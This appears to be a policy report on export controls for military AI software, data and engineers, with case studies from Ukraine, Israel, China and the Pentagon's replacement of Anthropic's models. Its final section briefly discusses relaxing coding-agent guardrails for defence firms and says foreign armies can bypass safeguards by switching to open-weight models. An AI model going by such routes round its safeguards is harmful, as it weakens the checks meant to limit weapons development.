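1. **Can the law tell military AI software and data from ordinary kinds?** Flynn thinks existing rules largely do so already. Weinstein and Wolf would rely more on the intended use. If neither approach works, chips and closed models become more attractive targets, because officials can measure a chip's performance or name a particular model.
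2. **Which input is scarce?** Feith says compute, while supporters of application-layer controls say specialised software, military data and skilled engineers. Supporters of model controls need only the newest abilities to be scarce, and only for long enough to prepare defences.
3. **Can officials detect breaches?** They can count chips, and the provider of a closed model can monitor its users. A copied dataset or a few weeks of an engineer's advice may leave much less evidence, and catch-all controls depend on someone learning what the buyer intends.
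4. **Would other suppliers step in?** If they would, a refusal costs the United States a sale and any influence that came with it, while the buyer loses little time. BIS accepted similar reasoning when it eased its drone controls in August 2026. If they would not, even a narrow control could delay a buyer for years.

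## Whether the law can tell military AI software and data from ordinary kinds

Control lists work fairly well for a program written to aim artillery, but much less well for a general platform that becomes a targeting system only when engineers configure it and connect it to guns. Several sets of rules might apply to such a system, and each distinguishes military from ordinary software differently.

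### What the Wassenaar list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List has one entry for software, ML21, and another for technology, ML22. The first part of ML21 covers software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce, operate or maintain other things on the list. A program that runs a listed howitzer's fire control therefore needs a licence, as the howitzer does.

ML21 also names software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence, which describes battle-management software almost exactly. It also names software that lets unlisted equipment do the military job of listed equipment, such as a package that turns a farm drone into a guided weapon. Another entry, ML5, includes military equipment for finding targets, fusing data and integrating sensors.

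Much of the application layer is therefore already on the international list, as Flynn argued it was under US rules. But the Wassenaar Arrangement does not define "specially designed". Suppose a company writes a program that combines drone video, satellite images and phone reports to show rescuers where people are stranded in a flood. An army then buys it to track tanks. The company did not design or modify the program for military use, so ML21 probably does not apply. If the company adds a module that ranks targets, ML21 probably covers the module and may cover the whole modified program.

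ML22 covers technology "required" to develop, produce or operate listed items, which Wassenaar defines as only the part "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that put the item on the list. Whether training data is controlled therefore depends more on the system being trained than on what the pictures show. Photographs of a tank aren't needed to build or drive it, but a developer may need them to make a listed targeting system recognise it. Selling the same photographs to a video-game studio would probably not need a licence.

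### Signs of purpose in a trained model

In his 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of military purpose at each of four stages of building a model: setting its goals, preparing data, choosing the learning method and its classifiers (algorithms that sort inputs into categories), and training the weights.

The goals should give the clearest evidence of military purpose if a contract or specification records them. Basic learning algorithms give almost none because people use them for all kinds of purposes. Training data falls in between. A farmer or an artillery officer could use the same raw aerial photographs, but people make many choices when they select, label and alter them. If the labels separate missile launchers from radar vehicles and someone has added artificial smoke to the pictures, the military purpose is fairly obvious. Brockmann makes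 an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled datasets, which involve fewer such choices to examine.

The finished model's classifiers and weights reflect these choices. An exporter can then ask whether the model gives a listed item one of its controlled functions, or whether integrating it into a system enables tasks with a high potential for misuse, such as violating human rights or the laws of war.

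This method is useful for a company that wants to obey the law, because the company has the contracts, labels and design notes. An official who finds only a file of weights has much less evidence. Brockmann also accepts that some general-purpose, off-the-shelf models and datasets will end up in sensitive military systems. Large language models are probably the hardest case, because a general model's weights are identical before and after an army adopts it, and an official cannot identify the new purpose by inspecting them.

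### Command systems under the US arms rules

The US Munitions List puts military electronics in Category XI. One entry covers command-and-control systems specially designed to integrate, network or employ defence articles (the ITAR's term for items on the list) that the list names explicitly. Exporting a system built to connect named missiles and launchers therefore counts as exporting arms. A military system outside this entry may still come under a Commerce Department entry for electronics specially designed for military applications. Exports under that entry normally require a licence for every country except Canada.

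Unlike Wassenaar, the United States defines "specially designed". The ITAR definition covers any software for use in or with a defence article, but then excludes some of it. Software can be excluded if its developer always knew that it would work with both defence articles and items outside the Munitions List, or if the developer made it as a general-purpose product. The developer needs documents from the time of development to prove this.

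The definition therefore favours companies that plan for civilian customers from the start. If two companies had nearly identical fusion programs, the one that wrote its program for an army and found civilian buyers later would have a harder time keeping it outside the ITAR. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) gives the example of Lattice, an AI system from the arms company Anduril, with uses ranging from inspecting undersea power infrastructure to military reconnaissance. To classify a particular version of Lattice, an official would need to know how Anduril developed it and what it connects to, as well as its uses.

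An exporter unsure whether the ITAR or the EAR applies can ask the State Department to decide by issuing a commodity jurisdiction ruling. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* calls these requests essential in ambiguous cases. The firm says officials often consider whether an AI function is uniquely military, whether the developer optimised it for the battlefield, and how deeply it is built into the weapon system.

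#### Eleven years of a temporary fix

The State Department has had trouble writing a lasting rule for intelligence software. In 2014 it revised an entry on systems that collect or exploit signals, then realised that exporters might read the new wording as excluding some intelligence-analytics software. It temporarily restored the older scope in July 2015 and has kept extending that change. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extends it again, to 30 August 2028.

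The repaired entry covers electronic systems, equipment and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. It would cover a program built for a spy agency to pick out a commander's radio from thousands of intercepted signals. Unless the department acts, the words about analysis and software will disappear again when the fix expires.

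The software has remained controlled during the delay because the entry has stayed in force. But officials have needed more than eleven years to settle one sentence about a product they already considered military, so they would probably struggle to write a good definition of military AI quickly.

#### Data and advice

"Technical data" under the ITAR includes information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defence article, along with directly related software. Friling Law thinks this can include model weights and training data. A dataset might qualify if it reflects the performance of a listed weapon, contains targeting parameters, or comes from simulations of controlled missions. The firm says classification depends on the information in a dataset, not its file type. Its reading is plausible, but it is one law firm's advice to companies, and such advice tends to be cautious.

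Rules on "defense services" are clearer for the engineers who integrate a system. These services include testing, maintenance and training foreign forces, as well as the help with developing, producing or using listed arms that Weinstein and Wolf described. Americans need the State Department's approval to provide them even if everything they rely on is public, so an engineer needs it even when using an open-weight model that anyone can download. Friling Law adds that a video call or whiteboard session can count as a defense service even if no file is transferred.

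The definition of a defence service still depends on a defence article being involved. If an American helped a foreign general staff use an unlisted program to plan operations, lawyers might disagree about whether this was a defence service. In July 2024, the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition and also proposed adding certain kinds of military and intelligence assistance to the Munitions List as separate entries. Classifying the software would then matter less, because the help itself would need approval. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reported in September 2025 that the final version was still only planned and that the proposal had received at least 27 public comments.

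#### The easing proposed in autumn 2026

More recent proposals would loosen the arms rules. PRIA's *State Department Alerts Congress on Arms Export Plans* (2025), a web page since updated with summaries of later documents, describes a review of the Munitions List and related definitions and exemptions, open for comment until 30 November 2026. According to the summary, the State Department wants to concentrate on the most sensitive items, remove others and create new licensing exemptions. The summary does not mention Category XI, so it gives no reason to think that command-and-control software would come off the list. In earlier reforms, many items removed from the Munitions List moved to the Commerce Department's list and still needed licences for some buyers.

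The State Department is also working on a "general license" that would approve some transfers to trusted allies in advance. Assistant Secretary Fleet White described the plan on 3 December (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). The licence would cover items of low sensitivity, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). It would make a military classification less of a burden when the customer is a close ally, and might make companies less anxious to keep their products off the list, but it would not change what counts as military.

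### Catch-all rules in the United States and Europe

The EAR's military end-use rule can require a licence for items that would not otherwise need one. It applies to a fixed set of products for China and several other countries, and to everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus. A stricter rule covers military intelligence bodies in certain countries. Under both rules, officials do not have to decide whether a program is military by nature, but the exporter has to know who will use it and how, or learn this from BIS.

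In July 2024, BIS proposed using the power over Americans' services that Congress had given it in 2022. The State Department published its own proposal the same day. The BIS proposal would restrict support for various foreign military, security and intelligence bodies, mostly in countries under a US arms embargo. It would also add controls on facial recognition that can enable mass surveillance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions to Be Tightened to Aid Human Rights Efforts*. BIS would not require a licence for services that the State Department had already authorised. Even if they took full effect, most of these rules would not affect the mid-sized state, which is not under an embargo.

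The European Union controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821. Member states license arms separately, using national lists that largely follow Wassenaar's. Article 4 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

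"Military end use" has a narrow meaning here, mainly building an item into military goods or using certain equipment to develop, make or maintain those goods. Putting a vision model into a missile would clearly count. Giving a general-purpose planning program to an army headquarters might not, even under an embargo, if nobody built it into a listed military item.

Article 5 applies even without an embargo. It covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items when the authorities tell an exporter that the items may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter must also report such a use if its own checks reveal it. Article 5 could stop a sale to the mid-sized state's police, but only if the item meets the regulation's definition of cyber-surveillance, which requires it to be specially designed for covertly watching people by monitoring,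 extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

That definition raises the problem of "specially designed" again. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines say that facial recognition is not automatically a cyber-surveillance item, because people also use it for purposes such as unlocking devices, but that software for analysing stored video could qualify. Visible police cameras are also difficult to classify, because a government could use them to track a whole population and argue that none of the surveillance was covert.

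### China's catalogue and the American data rule

China publishes a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The catalogue applies to transfers through trade, investment and cooperation, and can cover technical services as well as patents. A 2020 revision added several civilian AI techniques, including speech recognition, voice interfaces, and content recommendation based on analysis of users' data.

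China's catalogue lists certain AI techniques, regardless of whether their purpose is military. This makes it easier to apply, but it can cover a voice assistant for shoppers and omit an unusual targeting method. China controls arms and dual-use items under separate laws, and since 2023 it has also banned exports of otherwise uncontrolled civilian drones if they are intended for military purposes.

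The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, which Dagher wants to expand, classifies data by the people it describes. It restricts transfers to six countries of concern, including China and Russia, once the data passes a threshold within twelve months. The threshold is more than 1,000 Americans for faces and other biometric identifiers, more than 1,000 American devices for precise locations, and more than 10,000 people for health and financial records. Precise locations at listed government sites have no minimum. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it.

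The rule can therefore cover a collection of American faces even if the buyer wants it for a photo app, but it would not cover a million labelled pictures of missile launchers, because no American appears in them. If the mid-sized state is not a country of concern, it can buy the faces too, although an American data broker must make it promise not to resell them to a country that is.

### When publication removes a control

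"Public" means something different in each set of rules. Wassenaar defines the public domain as software or technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Its dual-use rules also exempt software that shops sell freely and that users can install without substantial help. This exemption fits a photo editor much better than it fits Maven.

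The EAR says that unclassified software and technology are not subject to its rules once they are published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. This can happen through:

- subscriptions open to anyone
- public libraries and collections
- open conferences and exhibitions
- unlimited distribution in any form, including on a public website
- submission to co-authors, editors or conference organisers with the intention of publishing

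A company can usually take ordinary software out of the EAR by posting it online, though some encryption software and files for making firearms are exceptions. This exemption covers most open-weight models, although it might be in doubt if the licence forbids some people from passing the weights on.

The ITAR's public-domain exclusion covers information that is already published and generally accessible. It lists newsstands and bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, certain mailed periodicals, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at American universities when the results are normally published. The list does not mention websites. Public release in any other form counts only if the relevant US government department or agency has approved it first.

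A company therefore cannot escape the ITAR by putting its targeting code online, and Friling Law points out that doing so may itself be a violation. If someone else has lawfully published the code, an American can share it, but helping a foreign army connect it to a weapon can still be a defence service.

### A real attempt to control a data pipeline

Entry 0D521, a temporary entry on the Commerce Department's list, came closest to a US control on the pipeline behind Maven's yellow boxes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) created it on 6 January 2020 for software that trains a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and three-dimensional data tied to places on the ground. The agency later described the software as an emerging technology.

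The entry applied only to software specially designed for this training that did all four of the following, as described by JD Supra's *Commerce Zooms In on AI Software* and Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*:

1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects in imagery, to extract positive samples, which show the object of interest, and negative samples, which don't.
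2. It reduced variation between the positive samples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained a deep convolutional neural network, a common kind of vision model, on both sets of samples.
4. It used the trained network to find objects in new imagery by matching their rotational pattern to that of the positive samples.

Rotation matters because a truck seen from above can point in any direction. Software that standardises the samples can turn every truck the same way before training. But a developer can skip this step and train a network on many copies of each picture, turned to different angles. The resulting tool might find trucks just as well but fall outside the entry. A tool operated by typed commands might also fall outside the entry, because it would have no graphical interface.

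The entry also did not name the satellite images, the finished set of labelled samples or a trained network sold without the training software. A buyer could have the labelling and training done abroad and import only the trained network, unless another control applied.

The four conditions were precise enough for a programmer to follow, but they described a program's technique and did not require a military purpose, so they were a poor way to tell military software from civilian software. JD Supra's examples of objects a user might mark are vehicles and houses. A program for counting damaged houses after an earthquake could meet every condition and need the same licence as one for counting tanks. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS decided each application separately.

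BIS put the software in a temporary control series whose entries last one year unless extended. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that BIS planned to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the arrangement does not appear to have adopted it. BIS extended the entry more than once, most recently through 5 January 2023 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*. Without another extension or a permanent entry, the software would become EAR99, the category for items subject to the EAR but not on its control list. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) describes EAR99 as the lowest level of control.

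Such entries are narrow partly because of the law behind them. Before BIS controls an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act requires officials to consider the technology's development in other countries, the control's effect on American development, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean thinks many AI software controls would fail this test, and describes the existing ones as narrow rules for niche products with closed weights. A broader 0D521 would have covered more techniques that armies might use, but also more of the ordinary mapping industry.

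### No agreed definition of misuse

Even with better technical definitions, officials would still need guidance on which exports to refuse. Treaties and agreed lists give fairly clear guidance for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Brockmann finds nothing comparable for military AI. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva Conventions require states to consider the risk of serious violations of the laws of war, but there is no agreed standard for when AI that selects or recommends targets creates such a risk. He mentions Israel's Lavender, a target-selection system, as part of this unresolved debate.

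On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to produce a text and that states have not decided whether it will be binding.

An agreed text could give export officials a use to look for, such as software that attacks people without a further human decision. It might help less with Maven, where a person selects the target and orders the strike. It also would not settle which kinds of population surveillance are unacceptable.

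### Classifying the buyer's seven inputs

If the mid-sized state tried to buy its whole targeting system from American suppliers and faced no special restrictions, the suppliers would probably classify the seven inputs as follows.

| Input | Likely treatment | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence for advanced data-centre chips in some countries; usually none for a drone's small computer | Measured performance and destination |
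| Open-weight model | No licence | Whether the weights are published |
| Labelled imagery | None for a general collection; State Department licence for data required by a listed targeting system | Why someone chose and labelled the images |
| Fusion software | Licence if developed for military use; usually none for a civilian product | The developer's purpose and records |
| Battle-management software | Licence for almost every destination if purpose-built | Whether it is a military product or a configured general platform |
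| Integration engineers | State Department approval for work on weapons | The task and the equipment involved |
| Updates | Usually the same as the product they update | The product's classification and any new function |

Chips and open-weight models are easy to classify because a seller can look up a chip's performance and destination, and anyone can check whether a model is available online. Most general models are easy to classify too, since BIS repealed the control on closed weights in November 2026 and no list entry now covers them solely because of their training compute. But a private version that a contractor has fine-tuned to guide the buyer's missiles is a different product and would probably need an arms licence.

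The engineers' work is also fairly easy to classify if they are American and will connect the system to artillery. The law is less certain if they only install a database at headquarters and the buyer's own programmers connect it to the guns. The EU's dual-use rules on technical assistance mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and military uses in embargoed countries, so national law may determine whether an engineer's advice to this buyer is controlled.

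The legal treatment of labelled imagery depends much more on its purpose. Suppose an American company sells the buyer 50,000 aerial photographs of vehicles, labelled as cars, buses and trucks. The seller would probably need no licence, because a road-planning agency could use the same set. If the buyer asks for new labels that identify artillery and its likely crew positions, for use in a listed fire-control system, the labelled images start to look like technical data. A buyer can avoid this problem by not disclosing its plans and adding the military labels at home.

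The fusion software and the civilian flood-mapping program both combine pictures and reports to locate things on a map, and both may rank places by urgency. Under the present rules, the company could sell the flood program to the state's civil-protection agency without an arms licence, and the agency could later pass it to the army. The sale would have been lawful if the company neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the agency planned to do this. A rule that covered every program with these functions would require a licence for that sale, but rescue agencies would then need licences as well.

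A commercial warehouse program usually needs no arms licence, even if an army uses it to move ammunition. But a logistics tool supplied as part of a purpose-built battle-management system may need one along with the rest of the system, even if the customer wants it only for delivering food and spare parts.

A supplier may therefore have good reason to divide its product. It could sell a general data platform without an arms licence and seek a licence only for the module that connects the platform to weapons and the engineers who install it. If the division is genuine, existing law lets ordinary trade continue and still gives the government a say over the military part. But the buyer could take only the platform and hire local programmers to connect it to weapons. The American sale would be hard to call illegal unless the seller knew about the plan or helped with it.

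## Whether integration and data are what buyers lack

A buyer that gets only a general platform must adapt it for military use itself, by collecting and labeling data, connecting the platform to its weapons and training its staff. If most armies can do this in a few months, controls on the application layer will gain little time, but if they can't, refusing an export could delay a working system by years. Several armies have tried, with different amounts of outside help.

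### Eight barriers in the US military

The US military has plenty of money and some of the best AI models, but it has been slow to use those models. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) tries to explain why. He drew on his own service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities. He took autonomous drones as his main case and sorted the obstacles into eight groups. The last column below is an addition that follows from his descriptions.

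| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Could an outside supplier remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Vision models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, and combat training data is scarce | Partly, with data, trained models or better chips |
| Cultural inertia | Helicopter units treated drones as assistants to pilots | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one armed drone | No |
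| Political obstacles | Congress kept an old drone that the Air Force wanted to retire | No |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Partly, with parts or finished drones |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019 | Partly, with a system that others have already tested |
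| Integration complexities | Units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Partly, with engineers and instructors |
| Oversight constraints | In Afghanistan, pilots sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No |

An export control can withhold only what a supplier could have provided. No foreign company can change how Congress votes or how officers win promotion, so four of the eight barriers would slow a buyer with or without export controls. Suppliers could partly reduce the other four. The study does not measure how many months each barrier adds, so it cannot show how much of the delay a control could cause.

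Steckler also uses "integration" more broadly than the companies that sell it. He means getting units to use and trust new equipment, which includes training, doctrine and logistics as well as technical connections. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which the manufacturer had designed so that an Apache pilot could take control of one in flight. The pairing still failed because the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and because busy crews had little attention to spare for an awkward connection. The Army kept the programme going until 2025 anyway. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a warship's captain already had what a supplier could provide, but he put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

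The American data shortage is also partly internal. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the Navy captures only a tiny fraction of it. The manager of an Army AI project complained in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. These forces have sensors but need a data pipeline, which an outside company can help build.

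The United States is unusual, however, because few other buyers have so many units, so much old equipment or so many purchasing rules. Steckler himself expects software for intelligence and decision support to be easier to build and spread than autonomous drones, but to meet many of the same obstacles.

His figures for Maven suggest how much difference the software can make. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official was right, the older process could not have kept up, but vision models alone could have done so on an average day. The specialised vision models therefore seem to have mattered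 more than the general model, at least for the number of strikes. However, some days were busier than average, and an official's round numbers are weak evidence.

### Ukraine's home-built system

Ukraine itself built Delta, its main battle-management system. Soldiers created the first version and the defence ministry developed it further, according to NCIA's *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) dates work on Delta by the ministry's innovation centre to 2016. Ukrainian forces used Delta to defend Kyiv in 2022, and the defence minister later ordered its use at every level of the forces, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

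A country much poorer than most of Palantir's customers therefore had a useful system about six years after starting work on it, and most of those years came before the full-scale invasion. The system was useful even though it was incomplete. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes another popular program, Kropyva, whose first users were artillery units. Delta and Kropyva share data but are not fully integrated.

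Ukraine had advantages that a peacetime buyer would lack. The war gave its programmers constant feedback from users, and officials cut the time for testing and approving unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that his unit stopped using a system if something went wrong with it. Ukraine built the application layer at home but relies partly on Western cloud services for computing.

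### What Ukraine gives its allies

Ukraine's other asset is its combat data. Avengers Labs, a platform run by the defence ministry's innovation centre, lets developers train models on footage and sensor readings from the war. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames, drawn mainly from Delta, and sensor data covering millions of detected objects. More data arrives all the time, and the Euromaidan Press headline *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates the scale.

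Ukraine opened this data to foreign partners in stages during 2026:

- **12 March:** The defence minister announced a government resolution that let Ukrainian companies and allies train models on the data. Foreign governments and companies had already been asking for it, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026).
- **24 August:** Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner to use Avengers Labs.
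- **25 September:** The British defence ministry invited proposals from companies and said that up to a dozen could take part.
- **November:** Denmark signed a letter of intent that also covers Avengers Labs, as described by Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

The partners work inside a secure system that prevents them from downloading the data. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release of new material to protect its troops. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes the arrangement as training models without direct access to sensitive databases.

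Steckler and Winter-Levy explain that Ukraine's partners would need it less if it handed over the videos. By keeping them, Ukraine can change or withdraw a partner's access, and a partner that leaves also loses the new footage it would need to keep its models up to date. In effect, Ukraine treats its data as AI companies treat their best models, letting others use it on its own computers. Because Ukraine decides who may use the data, this avoids much of the difficulty of defining military data in a control list. But the partners presumably leave with the models they have trained, and a model is easy to copy.

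*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the Ukrainian ministry's claim that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry has a reason to advertise its product, and the figure does not show how often the systems mistake something else for a target. Britain's interest is better evidence that such data is scarce, because Britain has strong universities and a large AI industry and offered Ukraine help from both in return for access.

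A licence for combat data could end up supporting domestic surveillance as well as weapons. A defence source told Janes that Britain might use Ukraine's data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). But the first British trial combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that act as a sensor, to protect a military site from "protestors and hostile actors". *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) suggests that airports, prisons and railways could use the technology later.

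The data will also lose value as tactics change, and artificial substitutes are improving. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that much of it is overhead footage of much weaker enemies. That footage would be a poor guide to a war in which both sides use large numbers of drones.

### Israel and China build with their own suppliers

Israel's Lavender is the best-known case of a targeting system made from a state's own intelligence records. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had trained Lavender on the characteristics of known militants and then used it to score most people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They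 put its error rate at about 10 per cent, and some said they had spent around 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Guardian, which also published the accounts, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, had developed Lavender.

The Israeli army disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the system or its records.

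On either account, Israel supplied the main components itself. No foreign company could have sold the army years of intercepted calls and surveillance records about the people of Gaza, and the unit had its own programmers. The unit depended more on others for computing, as Microsoft showed in 2025 when it withdrew some cloud services from an Israeli unit. The officers' accounts also suggest that a system can be badly trained even when data is plentiful. One said that the training set had included civil defence workers, which might have taught the system to treat people like them as militants.

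China's army also buys mostly from domestic suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the army published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and research institutes were leading suppliers, but newer private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. The award notices don't show whether the systems worked. Still, a military with this many domestic suppliers has little need for American integration engineers. Steckler adds that China has invested in ways to spread technology through its forces, which is where the United States struggles most.

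China has not fought a major war since its 1979 war with Vietnam. It can film its own exercises, but the soldiers in them are not fighting for their lives. Ukrainian or Russian combat footage might therefore be more useful to the Chinese army than another foreign software platform.

### Poland buys a licence and Germany wants the code

Poland and Germany chose different kinds of dependence in November 2026. Poland's contract for Maven gives it a working product from an experienced supplier, but even with a closed installation the country will need new versions, repairs and support for new sensors. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, whereas Terrill had described the platform as government-owned. If Toh and Mullins are right, even the Pentagon would have trouble giving another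 company the code and asking it to take over.

Germany signed a letter of intent on Ukraine's Delta system. The arrangement lets partners adapt the system to their own forces and help develop new features, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Germany will not get Ukraine's combat data with the system, and the two governments still have to agree on the legal and technical terms.

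Ukraine plans to share Delta's source code with several countries and keep sending them updates, its chief technology officer told Allison (2026) in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*. The first foreign user should receive it in 2027, but he expects early users to test the system, not rely on it in operations. A country that can change the code depends less on its supplier than Poland will, but it needs enough good programmers to make the changes.

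Both governments chose to start with someone else's software, although they have large armed forces and many engineers. Their choice supports the claim that battle-management software is hard to make, or at least that buying it is much quicker. It is weaker evidence of how long they would have needed to build their own.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was an unplanned test of how much the parts of a military AI system come to depend on each other. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on classified military networks, so people had built them into working systems.

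Other suppliers were keen to help. Stone (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small defence AI companies. Replacing the model took longer than finding a supplier. In September, officials were still preparing to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, a migration that Vincent (2026) described as fast-tracked in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

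By mid-October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir advertises its software as able to work with many models, so Sankar had a commercial reason to say so. In late October, Toh and Mullins still considered it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, before most of the migration.

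If Sankar was right, the change took less than eight months, which was quick for the Pentagon but longer than the estimated gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Fitting a new model into a working system can therefore take a user longer than waiting for a better free one. A sudden cut-off would have been worse. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacement, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours that June.

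Replacing Maven itself would probably be much harder. A replacement would need to do the work of all the older systems that Maven took over, connect to the same sensors and win over the same users. Maven's supplier therefore has strong leverage over an existing customer, but refusing a new customer would not necessarily have the same effect, because that customer has not yet built anything around the product.

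### Can general models replace special data?

If a general model could recognise a camouflaged launcher without special training, combat data would no longer be worth controlling. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* reports that current general models can reason about complicated situations, but are too slow for many of a drone's tasks in flight and have not proved reliable under changing conditions. Small specialised models react quickly but cannot handle many of the decisions a human pilot makes.

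Model size is another obstacle. An enemy may jam the link between a drone and a distant computer, so the model has to run on board, where weight and battery power are limited. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate assumes that current hardware limits and efficiency improvements continue, and it doesn't cover whether the model would react fast enough or fly well.

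GovAI still sees a use for specialised data. It wants the Pentagon to collect good data and share it with companies that train drone models. It also considers it a drawback that drone developers cannot fine-tune closed American models on military data. The best open-weight models, which developers can fine-tune, are Chinese. A general model may eventually need fewer labelled pictures to learn to recognise a new kind of vehicle, but combat data would still help it learn what the vehicle looks like through smoke, or how it moves when a drone is chasing it.

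Headquarters already need less special data, since much of their work is reading and writing. A general model can summarise a report about a bridge without having been trained on thousands of labelled images of bridges. But Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that the language models used to rank targets learned mostly from the open internet rather than from combat records, and that artificial data is not yet a reliable substitute. A model that summarises reports well may still be bad at judging which target matters most.

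Some buyers can avoid the problem by importing a finished product. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. The March 2025 CSIS study cited by Steckler found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although strike precision remained low. A buyer of such a module does not need any training footage, so a control on combat data would do little to slow that buyer unless it also covered small, cheap products made with the data.

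### Coding agents and the integration bottleneck

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could make integration engineers less scarce. By late 2026 the best agents could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much integration work looks suitable for them, such as translating one radar's data format into another, writing the code that puts the radar's reports on a map, and repairing that code when the radar's software changes. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making new AI software work on drones that workshops have built in different ways.

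GovAI recommends that AI companies closely monitor whether US adversaries use coding agents to develop drones. It also wants vetted defence companies to have access to coding tools with fewer guardrails, because the normal safeguards hinder writing code for military autonomy. Those safeguards may also slow a foreign army's programmers, but the army can switch to an open-weight model.

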